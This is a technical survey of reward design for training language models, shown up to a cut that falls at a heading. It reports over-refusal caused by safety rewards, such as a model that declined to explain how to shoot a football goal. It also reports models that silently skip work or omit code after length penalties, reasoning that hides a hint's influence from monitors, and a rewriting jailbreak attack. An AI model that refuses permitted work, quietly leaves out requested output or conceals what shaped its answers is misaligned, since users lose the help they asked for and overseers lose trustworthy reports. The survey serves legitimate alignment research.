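- Checks on explanations should count errors per statement, since errors per response fall automatically as the text gets shorter.
- Comparing results with and without the chain of thought shows whether it still helps. Before training, Kwiatkowski and colleagues' models found the reference answer more probable directly after the question than after their own reasoning, an early sign that this reward would work against it.

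## How safety rewards produce refusals, and how to avoid needless ones

A hard refusal declines a request tersely and without explanation, while a soft refusal gives a reason and may suggest an alternative. Safety training often makes a model refuse harmless requests too, which researchers call over-refusal. Refusals are usually much shorter than answers, so a model that refuses more often also writes less on average.

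### Why refusing scores well

A safety judge checks for harmful content, and a one-sentence refusal has almost no room for any. If the judge flags one sentence in a hundred, a 20-sentence answer has an 18% chance of being flagged at least once, compared with 1% for a one-sentence refusal. The same refusal also works for any prompt, so a model can refuse without understanding the request. Answering a sensitive question safely requires knowledge of the subject and judgment about which details are dangerous.

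GRPO can turn this small advantage into a trend towards refusal. Suppose a model responds to one harmful prompt with five refusals and three careful answers. The refusals all score 1.0 for safety, and the answers score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so every refusal has an advantage of +0.5, while the answers have +0.5, −0.5 and −2.5. Refusals to different prompts share much of their wording, so updates from thousands of prompts reinforce the same few tokens. Once all eight responses are refusals, their advantages are zero, so the safety reward can't move the model back towards answering.

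*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists overcautious responses among the common results of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

### Evasive answers in Anthropic's early assistants

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes this problem in early models, which recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimised harmlessness too much and helpfulness too little. A model could probably get a very good harmlessness score just by recognising harmful requests and replying with something like "I can't answer that".

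Anthropic's data collection method added to the problem. Crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two responses at each step. This helped the researchers explore the model's weaknesses, but the data showed what to avoid and contained little guidance on how to reply well to a harmful request. The researchers wanted a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it, a skill they called "hostage negotiation". They partly remedied the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

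The two goals conflicted in the reward models as well. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did significantly worse than chance on harmlessness comparisons, and vice versa. Larger models handled the conflict better. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times the weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that newer reward models trained only on harmlessness did best overall, except on tasks where an appropriate response was better than a refusal.

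In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) attributed the evasiveness of Anthropic's earlier assistant to crowdworkers having rewarded evasive responses. They replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model, which compared each pair of responses using one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. They trained the reward model on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human judgements of helpfulness. The resulting assistant was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections to harmful requests. Crowdworkers also rated it more harmless than the assistant trained on human harmlessness labels.

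Part of that advantage came from a change in the rating instructions. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers who compared the finished models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The older type of assistant had learned from labels collected without this instruction, so the crowdworkers judged it by a standard it had not been trained to meet. Its harmlessness rating fell late in training, probably because it was becoming more evasive. On a separate scale of absolute harmfulness, both types of assistant became less harmful.

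Too much training also made some models respond too harshly to harmful prompts or add stock reassurances, such as telling users that they were valued and cared for. A reward for explaining refusals can therefore replace short stock refusals with longer ones. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction, using many principles, and making the labels less extreme all seemed to help.

### Two reward tables compared

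A reward table can give refusal a higher reward than answering, even when its designers want answers. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen models on questions about images. Each prompt was labeled risky, harmless or ambiguous. Their outcome-only reward depends on this label and on whether the response contains a refusal phrase. Their answer-aware reward uses different scores, halves them, and adds up to 3 points for words that also appear in a reference response. The table gives the scores before halving.

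| Prompt | Outcome-only, refuse | Outcome-only, answer | Answer-aware, refuse | Answer-aware, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

On an ambiguous prompt, the outcome-only reward is 1.5 points higher for refusing than for answering. Both rewards also add 0.1 to any response of more than five words and deduct 0.01 per word, and the deduction widens the gap for longer answers. Under the outcome-only reward, a 10-word refusal therefore scores 2.0 and a 100-word answer scores −0.4.

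The answer-aware scores slightly favour answering. After halving, a refusal gets −0.1 and an answer gets +0.25, a lead of 0.35. But the answer loses 0.90 for its 90 extra words, so the refusal would still win by 0.55 if there were no reference term. That term is three times the square root of the share of the reference's words that the response contains. If the answer contains 36% of them and the refusal 4%, they earn 1.8 and 0.6, and the answer wins by 0.65. At these lengths, changing the scores for ambiguous prompts would not have been enough to make the answer win without the reference term.

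The outcome-only reward also favours refusing when a model can't distinguish risky prompts from harmless ones. If a prompt is risky with probability $p$, the expected score is $4.5p-1.5$ for refusing and $1.5-4.5p$ for answering, so refusing has the higher expected score when $p$ exceeds one third. With the same 10-word refusal and 100-word answer, the length penalty lowers this threshold to about 23%.

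A larger Qwen model judged the responses. The table shows the share it classed as reward hacking when every training and test prompt was either clearly risky or clearly harmless.

| Model size (parameters) | Outcome-only | Answer-aware |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Adding ambiguous prompts raised the smallest model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% under the answer-aware one. Refusals also became more common, especially under the outcome-only reward. The judge counted irrelevant and unhelpfully cautious answers as hacking, as well as refusals.

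The +2.0 reward for refusing ambiguous prompts can explain only a small part of the problem. The runs in the table had no ambiguous prompts, so that reward never applied, yet the smallest model's rate was already 42.6%. Other causes may include the larger stakes on risky prompts and the penalty for every word. Yao and colleagues do not report response lengths, so it is unclear how much the length penalty shortened the responses.

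Another experiment used an extreme reward that ignored the label. One exact refusal sentence earned +5.0, other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot" earned +1.0, and everything else earned −1.0. Responses over 15 words lost 0.5 for every five extra words, so a helpful 100-word answer scored −9.5. Hacking rates were 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with the average of the others in its group. These rates understate how often the models refused, because the judge did not count justified refusals as hacking.

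### Separate rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

If only harmless prompts reward helpfulness, a model has to tell the two kinds apart to score well on both. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, use this approach in a method called TARS. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and then used GRPO. On harmful prompts, the reward comes from an automatic moderation system that scores the final answer in several categories of harm. If $m$ is the highest of these scores, the reward is

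$$r_{\text{safety}}=\begin{cases}1 & m<0.1\\ 1-m & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

On harmless prompts, a general reward model scores the answer between 0 and 1. On both harmful and harmless prompts, the reward is zero if the response lacks the required reasoning format. A hard refusal in that format therefore still earns the full reward on a harmful prompt but should score poorly on a harmless one.

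Kim and colleagues first trained models on harmful prompts alone. The reward quickly reached its maximum and response length fell sharply. One of these models declined to explain how to shoot a goal in football, reasoning that the instructions might lead to injuries. When the earlier supervised data included some examples with empty reasoning, the model learned to skip its reasoning and refused the same question in one sentence.

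The final TARS recipe mixes harmful prompts with ordinary requests and with harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers tried five mixtures, from 10% to 90% harmful prompts. With more harmful prompts, the model became safer but refused more harmless questions. Across the mixtures, TARS balanced safety against needless refusals better than supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning without reasoning. Including the harmless requests that sound dangerous reduced refusals without making the model less safe.

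The paper shows most of these comparisons only as curves, but gives some figures for PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites a harmful request. Among responses with complete reasoning, the model trained on an even mixture resisted 94.5% of attacks, compared with 73.0% for the supervised version.

The paper also reports the average lengths of that model's reasoning and answers on Sorry-Bench, a set of requests a model might be expected to refuse.

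| Type of request | Reasoning, tokens | Answer, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 290 | 165 |
| Help with crimes or other wrongs | 306 | 249 |
| Potentially inappropriate topics | 372 | 316 |
| Advice that may need a qualified expert | 457 | 609 |

Kim and colleagues interpret the differences in reasoning length as a sign that the model thinks longer about less clear-cut requests. Answer length varies more, by a factor of 3.7 compared with 1.6 for reasoning length. Much of the variation in answer length could come from the model refusing most hate-speech requests and answering most requests for advice. The table covers only the trained model, so it does not show whether training made responses longer or shorter.

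### Competing rewards for reasoning and answer

TARS scores only the answer, and GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the reasoning as well. Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that reasoning trained this way often just confirms a decision the model has already made. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models. The models rarely explored harmful ideas in their reasoning, and when they did, their answers tended to be more harmful too.

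SEAR rewards a model for harmful reasoning followed by a safe answer. The idea is that working through a dangerous interpretation helps the model recognise when a request is harmless. On harmful prompts, a moderation system scores the reasoning and the answer separately for harmfulness. The reasoning earns its score, capped at 0.3, and the answer earns 1 minus its score. On harmless prompts, the response earns the average of its scores for helpfulness and for not refusing.

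When the researchers added the reasoning and answer rewards together, the reasoning became more and more harmful, and answers to harmless prompts became less helpful. The reasoning became less harmful when they left out responses whose answers were already fully safe, because the model was then learning only to be safe.

SEAR therefore calculates one advantage for the reasoning tokens and another for the answer tokens. Suppose response A has a reasoning reward of 0.3 and an answer reward of 0.6, while response B has 0 and 1.0. The totals are 0.9 and 1.0, so with a single advantage, every token in A gets −1 and every token in B gets +1. With separate advantages, A's reasoning gets +1 and its answer −1, while B gets the reverse. The model can then learn to combine A's reasoning with B's answer.

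Kim and Kumar measured safety under two kinds of attack and compliance on three sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous. They combined safety $s$ and compliance $c$ into one score:

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2+c^2}{2}}$$

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| SEAR, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.930 |
| Same model, both rewards added together | 0.910 |
| TARS, 7 billion parameters | 0.909 |
| Same model as SEAR, rewarded only for the answer | 0.892 |

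This formula is a poor measure of over-refusal because it gives unbalanced results a higher score than balanced ones with the same average. A model with 0.9 for both safety and compliance scores 0.900, but one with 1.0 for safety and 0.8 for compliance scores 0.906. A model that refused everything would still get 0.707. The separate scores appear only as points on a plot, so it is hard to judge how much needless refusals fell.

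Another experiment gives clearer evidence that the model can recover from harmful reasoning. The researchers replaced the beginning of its reasoning with harmful text from another model and let it continue. On two sets of harmful prompts, SEAR's answers averaged 0.901 and 0.815 for safety, compared with 0.869 and 0.769 for the model rewarded only for its answers. But SEAR's reasoning can contain harmful material, which developers would need to hide or filter. In one example, the model works through the steps of a blackmail scheme before it refuses.

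Exploring a harmful interpretation could make the reasoning longer, and fewer refusals could make the answers longer, but Kim and Kumar do not report response length.

### Rewarding help within safety limits

TARS and SEAR both give full reward to a hard refusal of a harmful request. Other researchers want more than a refusal even for these requests, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to add explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI used one such method, safe-completion training, for GPT-5.

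Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain why they moved away from a yes-or-no decision about each request. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two questions that asked for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered the neutrally worded question in full but gave a hard refusal to the one that sounded more suspicious.

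OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity so that the test became whether a response would make harm materially easier. A model may now give a general overview where it would once have refused, but it should still refuse when the user states an intention to cause harm. Supervised examples first teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

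$$r = h\times s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. The safety score falls with the severity of a violation. The helpfulness score counts direct help with the task and indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal or a safe alternative. Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final answer.

The table uses invented scores to show how this works for a request with both legitimate and harmful uses.

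| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Hard refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

Counting indirect help reduces the usual drawback of multiplying reward scores, because a model that can't fulfil a request can still earn a good reward by helping safely in another way.

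Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two models otherwise trained alike. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each.

- **Harmless prompts.** Safety stayed about the same and helpfulness rose slightly.
- **Dual-use prompts, where the user's intention is unclear.** Safety improved and helpfulness rose slightly.
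- **Malicious prompts.** Safety stayed about the same overall, with a small decline for requests about illegal activity. Helpfulness rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4.

The large gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the scale, which by definition gives a hard refusal 1 point and a refusal with useful alternatives up to 3. Human reviewers who did not see OpenAI's policy provide more independent support. They compared the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

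GPT-5's reasoning version also scored higher than o3 for safety, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of its unsafe responses posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may account for only part of these gains.

The paper does not report response length. Safe-completion training could lengthen refusals by adding reasons and alternatives, and shorten some answers by removing operational detail. Length figures would also help readers interpret the helpfulness ratings, because human raters and automatic judges often prefer longer responses.

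### How refusals distort average length

Average length over a mixed set of prompts can fall even if no answer gets shorter. Let $f$ be the share of prompts that a model refuses, $L_r$ the average length of its refusals and $L_a$ the average length of its answers. The overall average is

$$L=fL_r+(1-f)L_a$$

Suppose refusals average 40 tokens and answers 400. If the refusal rate rises from 20% to 40%, the overall average falls from 328 tokens to 256, a drop of 22%, although neither refusals nor answers have changed in length. If the model also starts to explain its refusals and they grow to 120 tokens, the average is 288, still 12% below the starting point even though refusals are three times as long.

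The same problem affects comparisons between training mixtures. Kim and colleagues plot response length against training steps and report shorter responses when they trained on a larger share of harmful prompts. If they averaged length over the training batches, part of the difference would appear even between identical models, because batches with more harmful prompts contain more refusals.

Averaging refusals and answers separately removes most of this distortion. But if a model begins to refuse prompts it used to answer briefly, the average length of its remaining answers rises even though those answers haven't changed. A fairer comparison uses only the prompts the model answered both before and after training.

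Sometimes the arithmetic also shows that refusals probably don't explain the whole drop in length. In one run of the Jev-as-a-Reward experiment, a Llama model's answers to ordinary instructions fell from an average of 444 tokens to 183. If each refusal were 40 tokens long and the model's other answers didn't change, it would have had to start refusing about 65% of those instructions to produce that drop.

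## What a length penalty trained on mathematics did to refusals, honesty and diligence

Developers usually train length penalties on maths problems because a program can check the answers. The trained model uses the same weights for every other request, so brevity learned on mathematics may spread to refusals, coding and advice. Two researchers looked for such side effects in a two-week sprint in February and March 2026. They found terser refusals and some skipped work. They also found that the trained models more often acknowledged in their reasoning that a planted hint had influenced them, which contradicts an earlier result.

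### The training runs

The two researchers used Arora and Zanette's penalty, which lowers the reward for correct responses that are long compared with the rest of their group and gives wrong responses no reward. Length included both the reasoning and the final answer. They trained Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, on about 2,400 maths problems, using GRPO with eight responses per problem and without dividing by the standard deviation. They also tested Arora and Zanette's checkpoints, which were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and relied mainly on the 7-billion-parameter one because they considered the 1.5-billion-parameter one too weak.

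Most comparisons are between a model trained with $\alpha$ = 0.4 and one trained on the same problems with no penalty ($\alpha$ = 0). This control matters because training on mathematics can change length by itself. In Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model, training without a penalty cut token use on three maths tests by an average of 15%, but by less than 1% when they stopped dividing the loss by response length.

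The researchers trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so training all the weights might have different side effects. Their error estimates cover the sampling of responses but not the variation between training runs, which can be large. They also checked that accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, but they sampled only one response to each of the 30 problems per checkpoint, so a loss of several percentage points could have gone unnoticed.

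### Terser refusals

The researchers tested refusals by giving the models 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception. A language model sorted the responses into full compliance, compliance with caveats, soft refusals and hard refusals. Hard refusals became more common in all three models. The increases from $\alpha$ = 0 to $\alpha$ = 0.4, estimated from the reported error margins, were roughly as follows.

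| Model | Increase in hard refusals | Increase in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5 percentage points | 3.5 |
| Distilled 7B | 8 percentage points | 7.1 |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | 3 percentage points | 2.4 |

Soft refusals fell, while the two kinds of compliance changed only slightly and in no consistent direction. The style of refusal therefore changed more than its frequency, and a developer who tracked only the overall refusal rate could have missed this. The researchers had also expected full compliance to rise, since an answer without caveats is shorter, but it did not do so consistently.

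The results give little evidence that the penalty made the models more willing to help with fraud. When they refused, however, they gave users a reason less often. The test contained no harmless requests, so it doesn't show whether over-refusal changed.

The evidence is weakest where the effect is largest, because some of the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's change in refusals could come from a general loss of ability. Arora and Zanette report that its accuracy on a 500-problem maths benchmark fell from 92.7% at $\alpha$ = 0 to 84.4% at $\alpha$ = 0.4.

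Maths training contains no requests that the model should refuse, so the reward can't have favoured hard refusals directly. The model plausibly learned a general preference for short outputs, and a hard refusal is the shortest way to decline, but the researchers did not test this explanation. Because the penalty covered the answer as well as the reasoning, a useful next experiment would be to penalise only the reasoning and see whether refusals still become terser.

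### Skipped work

Some of the text that a length penalty removes is useless, such as the discussion of the number line and Boolean algebra that Arora and Zanette's original 7-billion-parameter model generated before adding 1 and 1. Other tasks require slow, repetitive work to be done reliably, and a model that has learned to avoid such work makes more mistakes on them.

The two researchers gave Qwen3-4B a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelt word and asked how many spelling errors it contained. Before reinforcement learning, the model went through the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. After 100 steps with $\alpha$ = 0.4, its accuracy fell to 84%. In half of the wrong responses, it had checked whole paragraphs at once and reported no errors.

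In 100 attempts per model, 6 responses were wrong before training and 16 were wrong after. About eight of the 16 involved the paragraph shortcut, so the shortcut accounts for most of the increase. The model chose its method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty had affected its plan as well as its wording. Asking the model to work step by step brought back the word-by-word method.

The drop is about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive, but it was measured on a single text with a single error. It was also measured against the untrained model rather than the one trained at $\alpha$ = 0, so maths training without a penalty might have caused part of it.

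A coding test showed a different kind of shortcut. The models received the code of a class, which groups related functions called methods. They had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that used it and return the complete result. The researchers compared the untrained Qwen3-4B, a version trained without a length penalty, and their most compressed version, which was trained for 100 steps at $\alpha$ = 0.4 and 60 more at 0.6. Each model attempted each task 50 times.

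On two tasks, the compressed model's accuracy fell sharply. It wrote the new function correctly and began copying the class, but often stopped just before where the extracted method had been. In both tasks, the methods after that point needed no changes. When the researchers reordered the methods so that a later one did need an edit, accuracy recovered fully. The model was therefore leaving out text it only had to copy, while still making the necessary edits.

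The researchers regard this as mild laziness, because the model did the substantive part of the task. The omission can still be serious for a user who asked for complete code, since replacing the old file with the model's output would delete working methods and break any other code that called them. A language model that read the reasoning also couldn't detect that methods would be missing, because the compressed model did not write down its decision to omit them.

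The researchers found no clear change in ordinary conversation. They took 100 single-turn requests from WildBench, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and compared Qwen3-4B trained at $\alpha$ = 0.4 with the version trained at $\alpha$ = 0. A language-model judge, given only the answers, rated the two versions similarly for confident false statements, confusion, hostile or crude language, and giving too much or too little information.

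A sample of 100 can reveal only large changes. If 10% of answers had a fault, an increase of less than about 8 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), which used more specialised tests on other compressed models, reports that compression often weakened safety, resistance to false statements and performance across languages. Standard accuracy benchmarks missed this damage. A version of DPO designed to preserve these qualities cut reasoning length by 19.3% with much smaller losses.

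### Testing whether a model acknowledges a hint

A model's chain of thought is useful for oversight only if it reveals what influenced the answer, and often it doesn't. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how a hint can shift a model's answers to multiple-choice questions even when the model never mentions the hint in its reasoning.

Researchers at Anthropic developed a test based on this effect. A model first answers a multiple-choice question normally. It then sees the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. If it switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and its reasoning should acknowledge this. The score is

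$$F=\frac{\text{switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers that switched to the hinted option}}$$

The two researchers ran the test on 5,000 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, with several kinds of hint. They counted a response only if GPT-5.1-mini judged that its reasoning used the hint as evidence or justification for the answer. By this measure, $F$ rose with the strength of the penalty and the number of training steps in both Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B. Across checkpoints, the rise was roughly proportional to the reduction in reasoning length on maths problems.

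The two researchers say that Arora and Zanette found the opposite in a similar test, where models acknowledged the hint less often as their reasoning got shorter.

### Why the two results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of acknowledging a hint. Arora and Zanette's test searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". A model would pass this test if it noted the professor's opinion, said it would think independently and then chose the professor's answer. The two researchers counted that response as a failure because the model had not presented the hint as a reason for its answer.

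These definitions can produce opposite trends. For example, suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option before training and another 100 switch after it.

| What the reasoning does with the hint | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it as a reason for the answer | 20 | 30 |
| Mentions it but claims to think independently | 40 | 15 |
| Never mentions it | 40 | 55 |

A keyword search finds the hint in 60 responses before training and 45 after, while a judge looking for dependence on the hint counts 20 responses before training and 30 after. Both measurements are correct, but they would lead to opposite conclusions about the penalty.

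The researchers checked this on Arora and Zanette's own checkpoints. When they counted every mention of the hint, their rates fell within the 95% confidence intervals of the original rates for all but one checkpoint. When they counted only dependence on the hint, the rate rose for every kind of hint as the penalty increased.

They also had to try different hint positions to reproduce the original figures, because the rates changed considerably depending on whether the hint was at the start, middle or end of the prompt. Their main tests put it in the middle, where it changed the most answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) similarly warns about comparisons between studies, because they use different questions, hints and classification methods. It treats its own keyword counts as a guide to the direction and approximate size of an effect.

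The better definition depends on what the reader needs from the reasoning. Dependence is the stricter test of honesty, because a model that follows a hint while claiming to ignore it gives a misleading account. But someone looking for suspicious influences can use any mention of the hint, even one followed by a denial. If mentions become rarer while acknowledged dependence becomes more common, the reasoning explains the model's answers better but gives less warning of suspicious influences.

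The score also covers only answers that switched, and different models switch on different questions, so part of the change in $F$ could come from a change in the set of questions. Some answers switch by chance, without any influence to acknowledge. More chance switches would lower $F$, so they can't explain the rise.

### Shorter responses explain only part of the rise

The original models were more likely to acknowledge a hint in responses of certain lengths. The penalty might simply have made those lengths more common, without any other change in behaviour. To test this, the researchers sorted the switched answers of Qwen3-4B by length and calculated

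$$F_{\text{expected}}=\sum_{\ell} p_{\text{after}}(\ell)\,F_{\text{before}}(\ell)$$

where $p_{\text{after}}(\ell)$ is the share of the trained model's responses in length band $\ell$, and $F_{\text{before}}(\ell)$ is the original model's score in that band. The result is the score the original model would have if it wrote responses of the trained model's lengths.

For example, suppose the original model acknowledges the hint in 40% of short responses and 20% of long ones, and writes equal numbers of each, so it scores 30% overall. If training makes 80% of responses short, the change in length alone would raise the score to 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20%, or 36%. If the trained model scores 45%, then 9 of the 15 points gained, or 60%, need another explanation.

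In the real data, this unexplained share was about 59% at the strongest penalty. Among responses of the same length, those from models trained with a stronger penalty were more likely to acknowledge the hint. The calculation does not prove that the change in length caused the other 41%, which might also have another cause.

In all versions of Qwen3-4B, the score peaked in the same range of response lengths. Stronger compression could push responses below that range and reverse the gain. The researchers reduced the model's output to about 15% of its original length but could not shorten it much more without damaging the model's abilities.

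They also checked whether backtracking could explain the rise, measuring it by how often the word "wait" appeared per token. Training with a penalty made backtracking rarer on maths problems, partly because the longest correct responses contained more of it than the shortest ones. But on the hint test, among responses of the same length, those with more backtracking were more likely to acknowledge the hint. Less backtracking should therefore have lowered the score, but the score rose. They also looked for a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponded to honesty about hints, but the results were inconclusive, so the rise has no confirmed explanation.

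A second test supports the finding but doesn't explain it. The researchers showed the model its own reasoning and asked whether the hint had significantly influenced it. They also asked it to confirm that it had not relied on the hint, so a model that always said yes would get only half the points. When the original reasoning had mentioned the hint, the model trained with a penalty was more likely to admit the hint's influence. This held even when both models read the same reasoning from the original model.

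OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likewise reports that follow-up questions can reveal more about a model's behaviour. Most of the extra information appeared in the model's reasoning about the follow-up question rather than in its answer. *Lie to Me* similarly found that models acknowledged hints in their reasoning but often left them out of their answers.

### Predicting what a model will do

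Reasoning can be informative in ways other than acknowledging a hint. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also tested whether reasoning helps a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think on 2,223 competition maths problems, again with LoRA. To shorten the reasoning, they used ThinkPrune's fixed token limit, L1's target lengths and Kimi k1.5's comparison of response lengths within each group.

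Other language models predicted the trained model's answers, first without its reasoning and then with it. The measure was

$$\frac{a_{\text{with}}-a_{\text{without}}}{1-a_{\text{without}}}$$

where $a$ is the share of correct predictions. If the reasoning raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, it removes a third of the errors and scores 33%.

The prediction score fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mainly because the models answered less consistently. For example, the original Olmo model predicted diabetes almost entirely from a patient's glucose level, and its reasoning identified glucose as the deciding factor. After training with L1 and a 1,000-token target, its reasoning still emphasised glucose, but its answers no longer reliably followed the glucose level. Across repeated answers to the same question, the share matching the most common answer fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and the prediction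 score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

Shortening the reasoning did not always have this effect. Kimi k1.5's formula cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised its average score from 29.8% to 33.1%. Across all settings, changes in the score correlated much more closely with changes in consistency than with changes in length. Developers who shorten reasoning should therefore sample several answers to the same question as well as read the reasoning.

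### Detecting outside influence

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested whether another language model, the monitor, could detect outside influence from the reasoning alone. Their measure is based on multiplying the rate at which the monitor detects a real influence by the rate at which it correctly reports none. A monitor with rates of 80% and 90% would score 0.72 before an adjustment for answers that would have matched the influence anyway.

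When a model adjusted its advice to suit a user's views, the influence remained detectable even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. Results were worse for misleading remarks in medical questions, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a certain option. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models, but L1 with a 512-token target lowered them by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

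This partly conflicts with the result from the sprint, where responses that mentioned the hint without depending on it became less common. At the 512-token target, the share of Qwen3-4B's hint-following responses that mentioned the hint only as agreeing with the model's own medical argument rose from 11% to 37%. Qwen3-8B more often left the hint out.

The type of length pressure may explain the difference. L1 puts a length target in the prompt and penalises any departure from it, while the sprint rewarded brevity only in correct responses and set no target at test time. The questions and hints differed too. A direct comparison would need to apply each penalty separately to the same model and use the same hints and judge.

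Earlier studies cited by Lewis-Lim and colleagues differ on whether a length penalty makes it harder for a monitor to detect such influences. A 2025 study by MacDermott and colleagues found no consistent effect, while a 2026 study by Kaufmann and colleagues found that a penalty made detection harder on simple artificial tasks.

### Longer limits in training and longer reasoning in use

Length penalties can hide information, but Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that allowing longer responses during training made a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 harder to monitor. They trained the model on the same maths data with three maximum response lengths and measured how well a monitor could detect planted hints, again using the product of the two rates. The table compares the shortest limit with the longest. With the middle limit of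 6,144 tokens, the average was 0.34.

| Test questions | Limit of 4,096 tokens | Limit of 8,192 tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.47 | 0.30 | −0.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.41 | 0.34 | −0.07 |
| Science | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.06 |
| General | 0.27 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.07 |

The longest limit gave slightly better task performance but less informative reasoning. Xiong and colleagues suggest that this limit encouraged diffuse, redundant text. The reasoning became much less informative in programming but barely changed on general questions. These results come from one small model.

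OpenAI reports that models that think longer are generally easier to monitor. This is compatible with the result from the small model, because OpenAI varied how much reasoning a finished model used, while Xiong and colleagues varied the limit during training. A model trained under a tight limit may learn to write concisely and still reveal more when it reasons longer. OpenAI also names limits on reasoning length as a possible risk, since they give models an incentive to reason less.

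Xiong and colleagues measured attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. As their models' scores improved, the models' answers drew more heavily on the prompt, while stronger links from the answer to the reasoning tended to go with lower scores. This is a reason for caution about all tests with planted hints. Because a hint is part of the prompt, a model that refers to the prompt more often could score well even if its written reasoning had little effect on its answer.

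## Whether shorter or longer reasoning makes a model safer

Longer reasoning could plausibly make a model either safer or less safe. A model that reasons before it answers has more opportunity to notice that a request is harmful and refuse it. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a 2024 method that trains models to reason about written safety rules, relies on this. But a longer chain of thought also gives the model more room to write out harmful details, or to argue towards helping after recognising the harm. Some attacks exploit long reasoning.

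### Three comparisons that answer different questions

Researchers test the link between reasoning and safety in three main ways. The results are easy to confuse because each can be described as showing that shorter or longer reasoning is safer.

| Comparison | What differs | What a difference in safety shows |
|---|---|---|
| Switching reasoning off and on | The mode in which the same model runs | The effect of the mode, including any habits the model learned for it |
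| Training with and without a length term | One term in the reward | The effect of that term on the whole model, which may not come from length itself |
| Sorting responses by length | Nothing, since the researcher only groups existing responses | An association, which the type of request may explain |

Results from switching reasoning off are weak evidence about whether 500 tokens of reasoning are safer than 1,000. A length term in the reward can change a model's other habits as well as the length of its output, so even a well-controlled training experiment may not show what caused a change in safety.

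### Switching thinking on raised unsafe rates

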